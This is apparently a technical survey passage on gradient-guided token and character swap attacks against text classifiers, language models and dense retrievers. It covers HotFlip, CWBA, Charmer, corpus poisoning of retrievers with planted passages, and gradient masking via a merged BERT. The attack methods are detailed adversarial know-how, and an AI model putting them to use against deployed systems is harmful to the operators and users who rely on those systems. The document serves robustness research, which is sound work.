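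They also measured the size of the change directly. After an attack replaced one word in a sentiment example, the embeddings moved by an average of 0.83 of their original length in the LSTM and 0.56 in BERT. These figures support the claim that BERT's representation is more stable, but the attack chose its words separately for each model, favouring replacements that moved that model's sentence embedding as little as possible, and BERT had the benefit of pretraining. A shift of 0.56 is also much larger than the small perturbation the theorem assumes.

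Even a reliable difference in stability between architectures would not show which has more accurate gradients. If the theorem's conditions held in practice, swaps would change attention scores so little that the softmax would be almost linear, and the gradient would predict those changes very well. The small changes in attention scores that make a Transformer robust would then also make it easy to analyse with gradients.

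### Why no ranking follows

Each architecture includes networks with very accurate gradients and networks with useless ones. An attention head whose query matrix is zero averages its values, and an LSTM whose gates are nearly constant approximately computes a weighted sum. A max-pooling filter behaves linearly as long as the same window has the highest activation before and after the swap. Training can move any of these networks into regions where a linear approximation is inaccurate.

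Theory therefore predicts different errors in different architectures, but not which will do the most harm. A convolutional network should have positions where all candidates score zero. In recurrent networks, errors should come mainly from words that open or close gates. In BERT, they should come mainly from differences in embedding length and from swaps that redirect saturated attention. How often each error occurs depends on the trained weights, the text and the available tokens.

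## Direct measurements of how well gradients rank token swaps

Measuring how often these errors occur in trained networks is simple in principle. A researcher computes the first-order estimate for many swaps in a text, then makes each swap, runs the network again and compares the estimate with the actual effect. Testing every swap at one position in a BERT classifier takes about 30,000 forward passes, which a single graphics card can finish in minutes. Even so, researchers have published few such tests on text models. Most of the evidence comes from attacks, whose strength depends only partly on the gradient.

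### Measures of gradient quality

In the invented example from the first section, the three candidates had estimated changes in loss of 0.84, 0.74 and −0.65, and true changes of 0.25, 0.80 and −0.18. How good these estimates look depends a lot on the measure used.

Rank correlation compares the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example, the top two candidates have changed places, so the correlation is 0.5. Over a whole vocabulary, this measure mostly reflects the order of thousands of mediocre tokens that no attacker would use.

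Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the best swap is among the k highest estimates. In the example, the gradient ranks the best swap second, so it fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 2. This measure suits attacks that test a shortlist of swaps with forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. The prediction only has to put enough useful tokens in the top k, because the attack uses the exact loss to make the final choice. Top-k accuracy should always be compared with chance, which is 0.03% for the top ten of 30,000 tokens.

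Sign agreement is the share of swaps for which the estimate correctly predicts whether the loss will rise or fall. All three estimates in the example have the right sign, although their order is wrong. Sign agreement is a weak measure when most swaps change the loss in the same direction. If nine in ten raise it, a formula that always predicts a rise will be right 90% of the time. None of the studies below reports sign agreement.

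The most common measure is the gain over random tokens, meaning how much more damage the gradient's choices do than random ones. This gain is easy to misread when the attacker tests a shortlist, because part of it comes from having several tries. A fair control therefore needs a random shortlist of the same size. In the example, one random candidate raises the loss by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the gradient's first choice does (0.25). Testing the gradient's top two candidates and keeping the better one raises the loss by 0.80, while doing the same with two of the three candidates drawn at random raises it by 0.62 on average. Of the apparent gain of 0.51 over a single random token, 0.33 comes from having two tries and only 0.18 from the gradient.

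### Rankings in a Transformer text retriever

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* contains the most direct measurement on a Transformer. Its targets are dense retrievers, search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query. The attacker adds a 30-token passage to the collection, intending it to appear in the results for many unrelated queries. The loss is the negative of the average similarity between the passage and a set of training queries. This resembles a classifier's loss because the similarity is a weighted sum of the entries in the passage's vector, and a classifier's last layer also computes weighted sums.

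The token the gradient ranked first was the actual best token 9% of the time, and the figure for the top ten was 58%. The caption with these numbers does not identify the retriever or the positions. It is also unclear whether 58% is how often the best token was among the gradient's top ten or how often the gradient's top token was among the ten best. Either way, the ranking is much better than chance but far from perfect.

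The same paper compares HotFlip with a random control that tests the same number of candidates. The paper's version of HotFlip picks one position at random, tests the 150 tokens with the best gradient estimates there, and makes the best swap if it improves the loss. The random attack does the same with 150 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The paper also proposes an improved search that tests the five tokens with the best estimates at each of the 30 positions, which is also 150 candidates per step. If none of them improves the loss, the search moves on to the next five at each position.

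The five retrievers are all Transformer encoders but differ in training. Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, and Contriever-MS is that model fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of web queries with relevant passages. ANCE was trained with difficult wrong passages as negative examples, which were refreshed during training. DPR-multi was trained on four question-answering datasets and DPR-NQ on only one of them, Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which the planted passage reached the top 20 of 10,000 passages, averaged over four runs.

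| Retriever | Natural Questions: random | HotFlip | Improved search | MS MARCO: random | HotFlip | Improved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 66.9 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 31.0 | 65.7 | 80.9 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 93.6 |
| DPR-multi | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| DPR-NQ | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

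HotFlip beat random search in all ten comparisons, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On ANCE, it doubled random search's success rate for Natural Questions. On Contriever, the gain was smaller, partly because random search already succeeded on 80% of queries.

Gradient failure alone doesn't seem to explain the low numbers for the DPR models. Random search, which uses no gradient, tested about 300,000 candidates over 2,000 steps and did no better. Probably either few passages of this length can do much damage to these models, or passages that match the training queries work poorly on new ones. The differences between retrievers are also as large as any one might attribute to architecture, even though these retrievers have nearly the same architecture.

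The gain from the gradient is clearer when measured in computation. In one comparison, random search needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip's results with 30. The best of 900 random draws from a vocabulary of 30,000 ranks about 33rd on average, so HotFlip's 30 candidates seem to have typically included a token about as good as the 33rd best. This estimate is rough because two attacks can make equal progress overall without finding equally good tokens at each step.

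Some of HotFlip's remaining weakness came from its search. In a comparison of candidate sets from the three methods on Contriever, the best candidate overall came from the improved search more than 85% of the time and from HotFlip less than 13% of the time. Both rank tokens with the same gradient, but HotFlip picks one position before evaluating any candidates. On ANCE, spreading the same number of tests over all positions raised the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points.

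### Gradient-guided and random swaps in six language models

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether HotFlip-style swaps do more damage than random ones in decoder language models. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and two of the newer Qwen2.5 on 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The attack chose 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position, it used the gradient to select the 50 tokens with the highest estimates, tested them and kept the best if it raised the loss. The control replaced the tokens at the same positions with random ones from the whole vocabulary, so differences in position cannot explain the results.

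The loss is the model's average negative log-probability per token. GPT-2's loss on the undamaged passages was 3.92.

| Model | 5% of positions: HotFlip | 5%: random | 30% of positions: HotFlip | 30%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
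| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

HotFlip produced a higher loss than the control in every model at both rates. At 5%, the gap was similar across models, between 0.53 and 0.65. At 30%, it was about 1.2 in the Qwen models and between 1.5 and 2.5 in the GPT-2 models. The smaller gap does not show that Qwen's gradients are worse, because the two families split text into different tokens, which makes losses per token hard to compare. Qwen's vocabulary is also about three times as large as GPT-2's, so a shortlist of 50 covers a smaller share of it.

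Chan and colleagues also had the models continue the clean and damaged texts and measured how much the continuations differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 5%, the difference was 0.24 to 0.26 for HotFlip and 0.18 for random swaps. At 30%, both differences were much larger, at 0.61 to 0.64 for HotFlip and 0.57 or 0.58 for random swaps. The gap between the two methods was slightly smaller than at 5% in five of the six models and unchanged in the smallest GPT-2. In GPT-2 at 30%, HotFlip also moved the model's internal vectors further from those of the clean text than random swaps did.

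An appendix helps show how much of this is due to the gradient by reporting GPT-2's loss at 30% for shortlists of different sizes. With one candidate per position, the loss was 8.91, only 0.39 above the random control. It rose to about 9.8 with five candidates (0.22 per added candidate) and to 11.65 with 100. Most of HotFlip's advantage therefore appeared only when the attack could test several tokens and choose among them.

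The random control, by contrast, used a single token per position and kept it regardless of its effect on the loss. Chan and colleagues correctly attribute the difference in GPT-2's response to the selection of replacements, but that selection combines a gradient ranking with 50 exact tests. These results don't show how well 50 random tokens would have done with the same tests. Even the comparison of 8.91 with 8.52 is imperfect, because the one-candidate attack discarded swaps that lowered the loss. This helped the attack, but it may also have meant that fewer positions were changed than in the random control.

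Using a language model's loss adds another complication. Their formula appears to score the model on predicting the damaged text. If so, a swapped-in token affects the loss both as context for later tokens and as a token the model has to predict. The gradient with respect to the input embedding covers only its effect as context.

The gradient leaves out the loss from predicting the replacement token itself, which is large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a uniformly random token has an average loss of at least ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 under any model, compared with 3.9 for a token of the original text. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random should therefore raise the average loss by at least 0.3 × 6.9 ≈ 2.1, nearly half of the observed rise of 4.6, before any effect on later predictions. Exact tests can find tokens that are even less probable than random ones, but the gradient ranking doesn't take that probability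 into account. A classifier's loss has no such term, so the gradient's first choice may be more useful against a classifier than 8.91 suggests, and testing a long shortlist may help less.

### Where the useful swaps fall in the ranking

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined individual token swaps in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The goal was to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature, a direction in the model's internal vectors that often corresponds to something recognizable, such as talk of Marvel films. The search used greedy coordinate gradient, a later method based on HotFlip, with the negative of the feature's activation as the loss. A useful swap here lowers the loss, but the estimate is the same.

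For 50 features, the researchers took the sequences of texts that earlier searches had passed through and generated new token swaps for them. One batch of 64 swaps came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and another 64 came from the model's own predictions of likely tokens. They then recorded where the swaps that actually improved the activation ranked by gradient estimate.

Within the top 1,024, a token near the top was hardly more likely to improve the result than one near the bottom, but the highest ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate is noisy but occasionally ranks an exceptionally good token at the top.

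The even spread is weaker evidence against the gradient ranking than it seems, because the top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000. A ranking can separate the best thousand tokens from the rest quite well and still fail to order that thousand. In a sample drawn from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among higher-ranked tokens.

The test also showed that the ranking errors were systematic. Among the tokens to which the model assigned high probability, many that made improving swaps were at the very bottom of the gradient ranking. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. An attacker who tests only a gradient shortlist would miss them even if the shortlist were long.

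Evidence is mixed on whether gradient estimates get worse as the number of layers between the embedding and the target grows. The gradient search did better than a gradient-free beam search on features in Gemma's early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. This suggests that estimates do get worse with depth, although features in late layers may simply be harder to activate. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Its search looked for pairs of tokens whose internal vectors had a chosen degree of similarity. It found suitable pairs for the last layer, but for earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not consistently lower the loss.

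The researchers suspected that the steps were too large, so they excluded the tokens with the most extreme gradients and tightened the limit by a factor of five each time a step failed to lower the loss enough. This discards the candidates that the gradient ranks highest, which makes sense if an extreme estimate is often a sign that the linear approximation has broken down.

### Comparisons from DNA and RNA models

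All the text models in these measurements are Transformers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated estimated and true loss changes on text in a CNN, an LSTM or a state-space model (a newer relative of the recurrent network). There is therefore no direct measurement of whether gradients rank token swaps better or worse in Transformers than in CNNs or LSTMs.

The nearest substitute comes from genetics, which uses the same formula for a different purpose. A DNA sequence is a text with a four-letter alphabet, and biologists want to know how mutating each letter would change a network's prediction. Making every mutation and rerunning the network gives the exact answer, but takes three forward passes per letter. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) tested whether the one-hot gradient could replace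 these runs. The paper used a convolutional network that read 251-letter sequences and predicted how accessible the DNA was in 81 cell types.

Across 9,158 stretches, the estimated and true effects had an average correlation of 0.70, computed on values rather than ranks. The researchers then changed one feature of the network or its training at a time.

| Version of the network | Average correlation |
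|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 |
| With fewer layers | 0.70 |
| Without batch normalization | 0.68 |
| With max-pooling | 0.66 |
| With ReLU activation functions | 0.61 |
| Trained without randomly shifting the sequences | 0.74 |
| Trained with a squared-error loss | 0.76 |
| Trained with AdamW | 0.82 |

Max-pooling made the estimates somewhat worse, as the theory predicts. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and also has a sharp bend where the gradient jumps, made them even worse. AdamW, a training algorithm that also shrinks the weights, had the largest effect. It raised the correlation by 0.12, more than any change in the network's design raised or lowered it.

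Gradient quality also changed during training. The correlation reached 0.85 after seven passes through the training data but had fallen to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best on new sequences. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network learned simple additive effects first and interactions between letters later. The interactions made it more accurate but harder to approximate with a straight line. In line with this, the AdamW version had better gradients but made worse predictions.

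*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (Valencia and Hendrix, 2023) reports a similar trade-off in networks that classify whether an RNA molecule codes for a protein. One version was trained only to classify. Another, with the same general design, was also trained to output the protein sequence. The extra task improved classification (from 0.911 to 0.961 on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms), but gradients then predicted the effects of mutations much less well. The best of several gradient-based estimates for the version with the extra task scored well below the worst for the classification-only version. Valencia and Hendrix chose the number of layers and their width separately for each task, so some of the difference may come from size.

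Averaging the gradient over several points between the original letter and the new one gave a better estimate than the plain first-order method. This supports the view that curvature along that path causes much of the error. Like the quadratic correction, averaging would be of little help to a text attacker, because each candidate needs its own extra passes through the model.

DNA has no embedding table and only three possible swaps at each position, so a correlation of 0.70 there is weak evidence about the correlation for an LSTM or a CNN that reads English. The studies do give a reason to distrust simple comparisons between architectures, because changing the training algorithm can move the correlation by 0.12 in one network. A difference of that size between one BERT and one LSTM could easily come from differences in training.

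### Misleading gradients and gradient masking

The BERT classifier that Wang and colleagues manipulated is an extreme case of this, since its gradients changed while its predictions hardly did. They added the output of a much smaller Transformer to that of a fine-tuned BERT. They trained the small network to concentrate its gradient on chosen words, such as the first word or the stop words, and to give every category the same score.

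Adding the same amount to every category's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so BERT alone determined the prediction. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the small network's gradient was so large that it dominated the total. A developer could hide the addition by merging the two networks layer by layer. Each merged weight matrix holds BERT's weights in one block, the small network's in another and zeros everywhere else. The merged model runs on the standard code for the larger version of BERT.

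An output that barely changes can still have a large gradient. For example, the function 0.01 × sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. If BERT's own output has a slope of 1 at some point, adding this function can raise the slope there to 11, while a jump of length 1 still changes the sum by about as much as it would have changed BERT's output alone. Because token embeddings are isolated points, a network can be steep at every one of them without that steepness causing a real difference in output between tokens.

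Integrated gradients, an explanation method that adds up gradients along a line from a zero embedding to the real one, was almost unaffected by the manipulation. It ranked the first word as the most important in 2.8% of sentiment examples for the manipulated model and 2.2% for the original BERT. The manipulated model's ordinary gradient nearly always ranked that word first. This difference is consistent with short ripples, which largely cancel when gradients are added up along a line but remain in a gradient measured at one point.

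When the false gradient pointed to the first word, HotFlip typically wasted one flip and then recovered. When it pointed to stop words, HotFlip tried to replace all of them before trying the words that mattered. In the strongest version, Wang and colleagues also trained BERT itself to have small gradients, and the attack then needed an average of 6.6 flips on sentiment examples and 5.5 on a language-inference task. Their HotFlip, like AllenNLP's, chose the position by the length of the gradient alone, which made it especially vulnerable to false gradients. An attack that tests a few candidates at every position should be less affected.

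Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with two-layer LSTMs, and the share of sentences in which the first word had the largest gradient score rose from 2% to 81%. They did not run HotFlip on the merged LSTM, but the result means that gradients can be misleading in LSTMs as well as Transformers without an obvious sign in the predictions.

Researchers call this condition gradient masking. The model's gradients mislead an attacker even though damaging inputs exist nearby, so the model looks more robust than it is to anyone who attacks it with a gradient method. Wang and colleagues' merged classifier nearly always made the same predictions as the original, so most swaps that fooled the original probably fooled the merged version too. They did not test this directly, but an easy test would be to find damaging swaps with the original model's gradients and make the same swaps in the merged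 one.

When there is no otherwise identical model with reliable gradients for comparison, the usual check is an attack that ignores gradients. If random search with a shortlist finds successful attacks on texts where a gradient attack with the same number of forward passes fails, the gradient is probably misleading. If both fail, the model may be robust or both searches may be too weak, and only a larger search can show which. For a short text, testing every single-token swap shows whether any one-token attack can succeed.

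## Character edits and subword tokens

HotFlip's strongest results came from flipping single characters in a network that read text one character at a time. Most Transformers do not take characters as input. BERT's tokenizer splits text into subword tokens before it reaches the network, and a common word such as "boston" is a single token with one row in the embedding table. The backward pass ends at that row, so there is no derivative with respect to the "t" in "boston".

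A typo also changes the input in a way the swap score cannot measure. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of replacing the "t" in "boston" with an "f". The vocabulary does not contain "bosfon", so the tokenizer splits it into "bo", "sf" and "on". This replaces one token with three and moves every later token two places along. The score (e_b − e_a) · g compares two embeddings at one position with the rest of the text unchanged, but "bosfon" has no single embedding to use as e_b.

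*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same mismatch in attacks on chat models, and its remedy is to edit tokens instead of characters. In principle, an attacker could also treat the typo as a swap at every later position, much as HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips. But in a text of 50 tokens, that could mean adding up estimates for dozens of large changes in embedding space, each with its own error.

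### Building typos from subword tokens

Liu and colleagues get around the obstacle by replacing tokens to create what look like typos. A subword vocabulary contains many short pieces that attach to the piece before them, and replacing one of these with another looks like a misspelling.

The CWBA attack starts by ranking the words in the input. It tries to lower a loss equal to the correct category's score minus the highest score of any wrong category, plus a safety margin. The gradient of this loss gives a vector for each token, and the attack ranks each word by the average length of its tokens' vectors. The ranking does not depend on what might replace the word.

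The attack then splits each of the top words into at least three pieces, even if the tokenizer would leave the word whole. The first piece is the longest available from the first half of the word, the last is the longest available from the second half, and the ordinary tokenizer splits the letters between them. Long pieces are less likely to merge with neighbouring letters later, because the vocabulary contains few longer combinations. It has all 26 one-letter attachable pieces and 65% of the possible two-letter ones, but only 8% of the three-letter ones.

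Only the middle pieces change. The attack gives the network a weighted mixture of embeddings at each of these positions (a Gumbel-softmax relaxation) and adjusts the mixture weights by gradient descent for up to 300 steps. Two extra terms in the objective favour pieces that have the same length as the original and look like it. To measure visual similarity, Liu and colleagues rendered every piece in Helvetica and compared the images using an image-recognition network.

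Finally, the attack joins the best pieces into ordinary text and sends it through the model's tokenizer. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the attack starts again with more words, from two up to fifteen.

Liu and colleagues tested CWBA on BERT and three related Transformers, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent on AG News texts and Yelp reviews.

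| Model | AG News: clean | AG News: attacked | Yelp: clean | Yelp: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.8 | 2.8 | 96.9 | 3.7 |
| BERT | 95.1 | 3.2 | 97.3 | 4.0 |
| XLNet | 94.6 | 4.6 | 96.5 | 5.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.7 | 7.5 | 97.2 | 8.4 |

The four models rank in the same order on both datasets, but the differences are small and may come from their tokenizers, since the attack can only use tokens in each model's vocabulary.

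The attack on BERT changed an average of 17.3 characters per news text, a heavier edit than HotFlip's single typos. In one story, it changed "economy" to "econ0my", among other edits, and BERT's label moved from Business to Science/Technology. Human judges correctly classified 90.3% of a sample of clean AG News texts and 80.8% of the attacked versions. Some texts had therefore become hard to read, but this explains little of the drop in BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%.

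The results show that a Transformer's gradients can guide a character attack, but they don't show that HotFlip's estimate is accurate. CWBA avoids much of the curvature error in HotFlip's long jumps by moving in small steps through mixtures of tokens and recomputing the gradient each time.

### Where to edit and what to write there

Liu and colleagues also ran CWBA on randomly chosen words. BERT's accuracy on AG News was then 54.2%, compared with 3.2% when they used the gradient to choose the words, even though the random version changed more characters (26.7 per text). On CoNLL-2003, where the task is to label names in text, the F1 score was 59.4 with random words and 9.1 with words chosen using the gradient.

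The length of the gradient is therefore a good guide to where BERT is sensitive. It is less clear how much better it is than other guides, because words chosen at random are often ones like "of" that hardly matter to the topic of a news story. The query-only attack DeepWordBug reduced accuracy to 23.7%.

The ablation does not test the choice of replacement, because both versions optimized the middle pieces in the same way. Testing it would require keeping the gradient's choice of words and replacing the middle pieces with random ones of similar length, which Liu and colleagues do not report doing.

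Liu and colleagues report that when the tokenizer processed the finished text, 31.2% of the edited words did not split into the pieces that the optimizer had chosen. For example, the pieces "bo", "sl" and "on" spell "boslon", which the tokenizer splits into "bos" and "lon". The classifier then receives tokens that the attack never evaluated, yet this caused only about 3% attack failures. This indirectly suggests that much of the damage may come from destroying the original word's token, and that the exact replacement pieces may matter less. If so, a random misspelling of the right word might often work too.

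Liu and colleagues attribute 35% of failed attacks to retokenization and the other 65% to poor optimization. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 3%. If 3% of all attacks failed because of retokenization, and these were 35% of the failures, then about 8.6% of all attacks would have failed. But on BERT, the failure rate was about 3.4% for AG News and no more than 7% for any of the four text-classification datasets. The 3% may refer only to the words that split differently, or to a wider set of models and tasks.

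Training BERT on a mixture of original and attacked texts raised its accuracy under CWBA on AG News from 3.2% to 60.3%. At least part of this improvement was probably real rather than an effect of gradient masking, because accuracy under DeepWordBug, which uses no gradients, also rose, from 23.7% to 57.9%.

### Typos in the words with the largest gradients

An earlier experiment used the gradient only to choose which word to misspell. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) put keyboard typos, such as missing letters, swapped adjacent letters and slips to a nearby key, into film-review sentences from SST and measured the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT. At each step, the attack picked the word containing the token with the longest gradient vector, generated several typos of it and used the classifier's output to choose among them. One control did the same to the word with the smallest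 gradient, and the other to a random word.

| Maximum typos per sentence | Accuracy: largest gradient | Smallest gradient | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

The first typo lowered the score by 23.9 percentage points when the word was chosen by gradient, about three and a half times the drop when it was chosen at random. (Another table in the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for this case.) Gradient choice also made the attack stronger in a question-answering task, where one typo in the question reduced BERT's share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 23.6%, compared with 35.6% for a randomly chosen word.

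With more typos, the gradient attack on film reviews stopped lowering accuracy at 53%, and random choice overtook it at seven typos. Sun and colleagues explain that the words with the largest gradients already contained typos by then, and the attack kept returning to them. They also note that 53% is close to chance for two categories. However, an attacker who selects edits because they cause errors can push accuracy below chance, and random choice pushed it well below, so the model was not robust at that point. The gradient may still have been right, since a word can remain sensitive after every available typo of it has failed. The search lacked a rule for moving on to other words, and Sun and colleagues suggest mixing gradient and random choice.

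Tokenization helps explain why small typos do so much damage. In one sentence, changing "inspire" to "inspird" gave BERT the pieces "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little to do with the original word. Inserting a letter did less harm than the other kinds of typo, apparently because a word like "applee" can keep most of its original tokens.

Sun and colleagues also tested the typos made for BERT on two recurrent classifiers. One typo per sentence reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used only word embeddings from 85.4% to 79.0%. A smaller drop than BERT's is expected because the typos were made for BERT, and the result provides no information about the recurrent network's own gradients.

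### Gradients against exact tests

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, compared CWBA with Charmer, their own query-only attack. Charmer first measures the classifier's sensitivity at every character and every gap between characters, usually by putting a space there and recording the loss. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions, tries deletion and every character of the alphabet at each one, and makes the edit with the highest true loss. It then repeats this on the edited text. Charmer has no retokenization problem because it runs the whole text through the tokenizer each time.

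On AG News with BERT, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of texts with an average of 3.7 character edits, while CWBA succeeded on 86.7% with 15.7. Charmer took 9 seconds per text and CWBA took 174, although Liu and colleagues had reported only 6.1 queries per text for CWBA, compared with 319 for DeepWordBug. That count apparently leaves out CWBA's optimization steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Charmer also needs many queries, about 2,100 forward passes per edit for a news text of 240 characters and an alphabet of 82. But a graphics card can process these in large batches, while CWBA's steps must run one after another.

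CWBA did worse in this comparison than in Liu and colleagues' own test, where its success rate, calculated from the accuracies, was about 97%. The two tests used different fine-tuned copies of BERT. On SST-2, the two-category version of SST, CWBA's success rate was 72.9% for BERT and 49.8% for RoBERTa, while Charmer succeeded on nearly every sentence. CWBA and Charmer differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the gradient's effect.

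An appendix replaces Charmer's exact tests with a gradient method. The attack still builds the candidate sentences, but it pads them to equal length and gives BERT a single weighted average of their embeddings. Gradient ascent increases the weights of sentences that seem to raise the loss, and the attack chooses the sentence with the largest final weight. The table compares the two versions on BERT. MNLI, QNLI and RTE test whether a model can tell if one text supports or answers another.

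| Dataset | Success rate: gradient | Success rate: exact tests | Edits: gradient | Edits: exact tests | Seconds: gradient | Seconds: exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.9% | 98.5% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| MNLI | 99.1% | 100% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| QNLI | 81.2% | 97.7% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| RTE | 72.6% | 97.0% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| SST-2 | 97.5% | 100% | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

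Exact tests had a higher success rate on every dataset, and the gradient version saved little time on AG News and SST-2. This is the most direct evidence here for using exact tests to choose a replacement. However, the gradient version uses its top-ranked candidate without testing a shortlist, and gradient rankings are weakest at picking the single best candidate.

The averaging probably also hurts the gradient, because character edits can change the number of tokens. If one candidate turns "boston" into three tokens, every later word in that sentence shifts two positions, and the average blends unrelated words at each of those positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest combining the speed of the gradient version with the accuracy of exact tests. One way would be to use the gradient to shorten the list of candidates before testing them.

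### Transformers that read characters or bytes

Some Transformers avoid this obstacle because they don't use subword tokens. Google's CANINE reads characters, and its ByT5 reads bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per letter in plain English). HotFlip should run on a ByT5 classifier almost unchanged, since Ebrahimi and colleagues require only that the classifier be differentiable. Comparing that classifier with an LSTM that reads the same bytes would be the cleanest test of how architecture affects gradient quality, because a single edit would change both networks' input in the same way. Their training would also have to match, given how much the training task mattered in the RNA networks of Valencia and Hendrix.

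No one appears to have published a gradient attack on CANINE, ByT5 or a newer byte-level Transformer. Measuring gradient quality directly would take little computation. A 200-character text has 18,800 possible single-character swaps, if each character can be replaced by any of 94 other printable characters. Testing them all takes fewer forward passes than testing every token in BERT's vocabulary at one position.

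Researchers have instead tested byte-level models on fixed kinds of noise. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) uses five, including one that capitalizes the whole text and puts spaces between the letters, and reports that its byte-level model is more robust than models with tokenizers. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a model that builds word vectors from bytes handled scrambled, random and missing characters better than a tokenizer-based model did. When the prompt was in capitals, the tokenizer-based model's accuracy fell three times as much as the other model's.

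*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares seven-billion-parameter models on programming problems. The tokenizer-based model solved 32.9% of the original problems and 14.9% under perturbation, while the byte-level model solved 26.2% and 18.7%. The differences are smaller in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), which uses clean and noisy versions of a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Averaged over both versions, a new byte-level design scored 29.0% and a Transformer scored 27.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

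This kind of noise is the same for every model, whereas an attacker looks for the edit that one particular model handles worst. A byte-level model could handle nearly all random typos and still fail on a few that an attacker would find using gradients. The tests also use no gradients, so they cannot show whether reading bytes makes first-order estimates more accurate.

The closest gradient results for character inputs come from translation. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, attacked a model with convolutional and recurrent layers. They edited words throughout the text, choosing the edits either by gradient or at random, so the comparison mostly tests the choice of edit rather than its location. With character flips, translations from French scored 4.27 BLEU when the new characters were chosen by gradient and 6.98 when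 they were chosen at random (lower is worse). With swaps of neighbouring characters, which leave far fewer options, random choice did slightly more damage than the gradient in German and Czech. The gradient seems to help most when there are many possible replacements, and a subword vocabulary offers far more than an alphabet.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares LSTM and Transformer translators that use the same input unit, either words or subwords. Swapping characters within words reduced translation quality by 18.7% to 19.8% in the subword LSTMs and by 17.0% to 18.4% in the subword Transformers, depending on the language. The Transformers also suffered slightly less among the word-based models. But when the attack replaced words with near neighbours in embedding space, the word-based Transformers suffered more than the LSTMs. Even with the same input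 unit, the more vulnerable architecture therefore depends on which edits the attacker may make.

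## Token-level gradient attacks on fine-tuned Transformers

Gradient-flip attacks suit a Transformer best when the attacker may replace whole tokens. BERT's embedding table has rows for both the old and new tokens, and the number of positions stays the same, so the HotFlip score applies without modification. Retokenization can still interfere, but less often than with typos. Researchers have published few tests of plain flips on BERT-type classifiers, and the success rates range from about 1% to 70%.

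### Direct flips

The weakest result comes from *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, where HotFlip barely affected RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture and better pretraining. Accuracy fell from 95% to 94% on AG News, from 94% to 92% on SST-2, from 89% to 87% on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and from 89% to 80% on requests to a digital assistant. (Another table in the paper gives lower starting accuracies, between 76% and 87%.)

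RoBERTa's robustness can't explain these small drops, because damaging edits were easy to find without gradients. In the same experiment, a baseline attack rewrote the texts at random, using words sampled from a masked language model (a network trained to fill in missing words). It reduced accuracy to 89% on AG News, 72% on SST-2, 82% on Rotten Tomatoes and 64% on the assistant requests.

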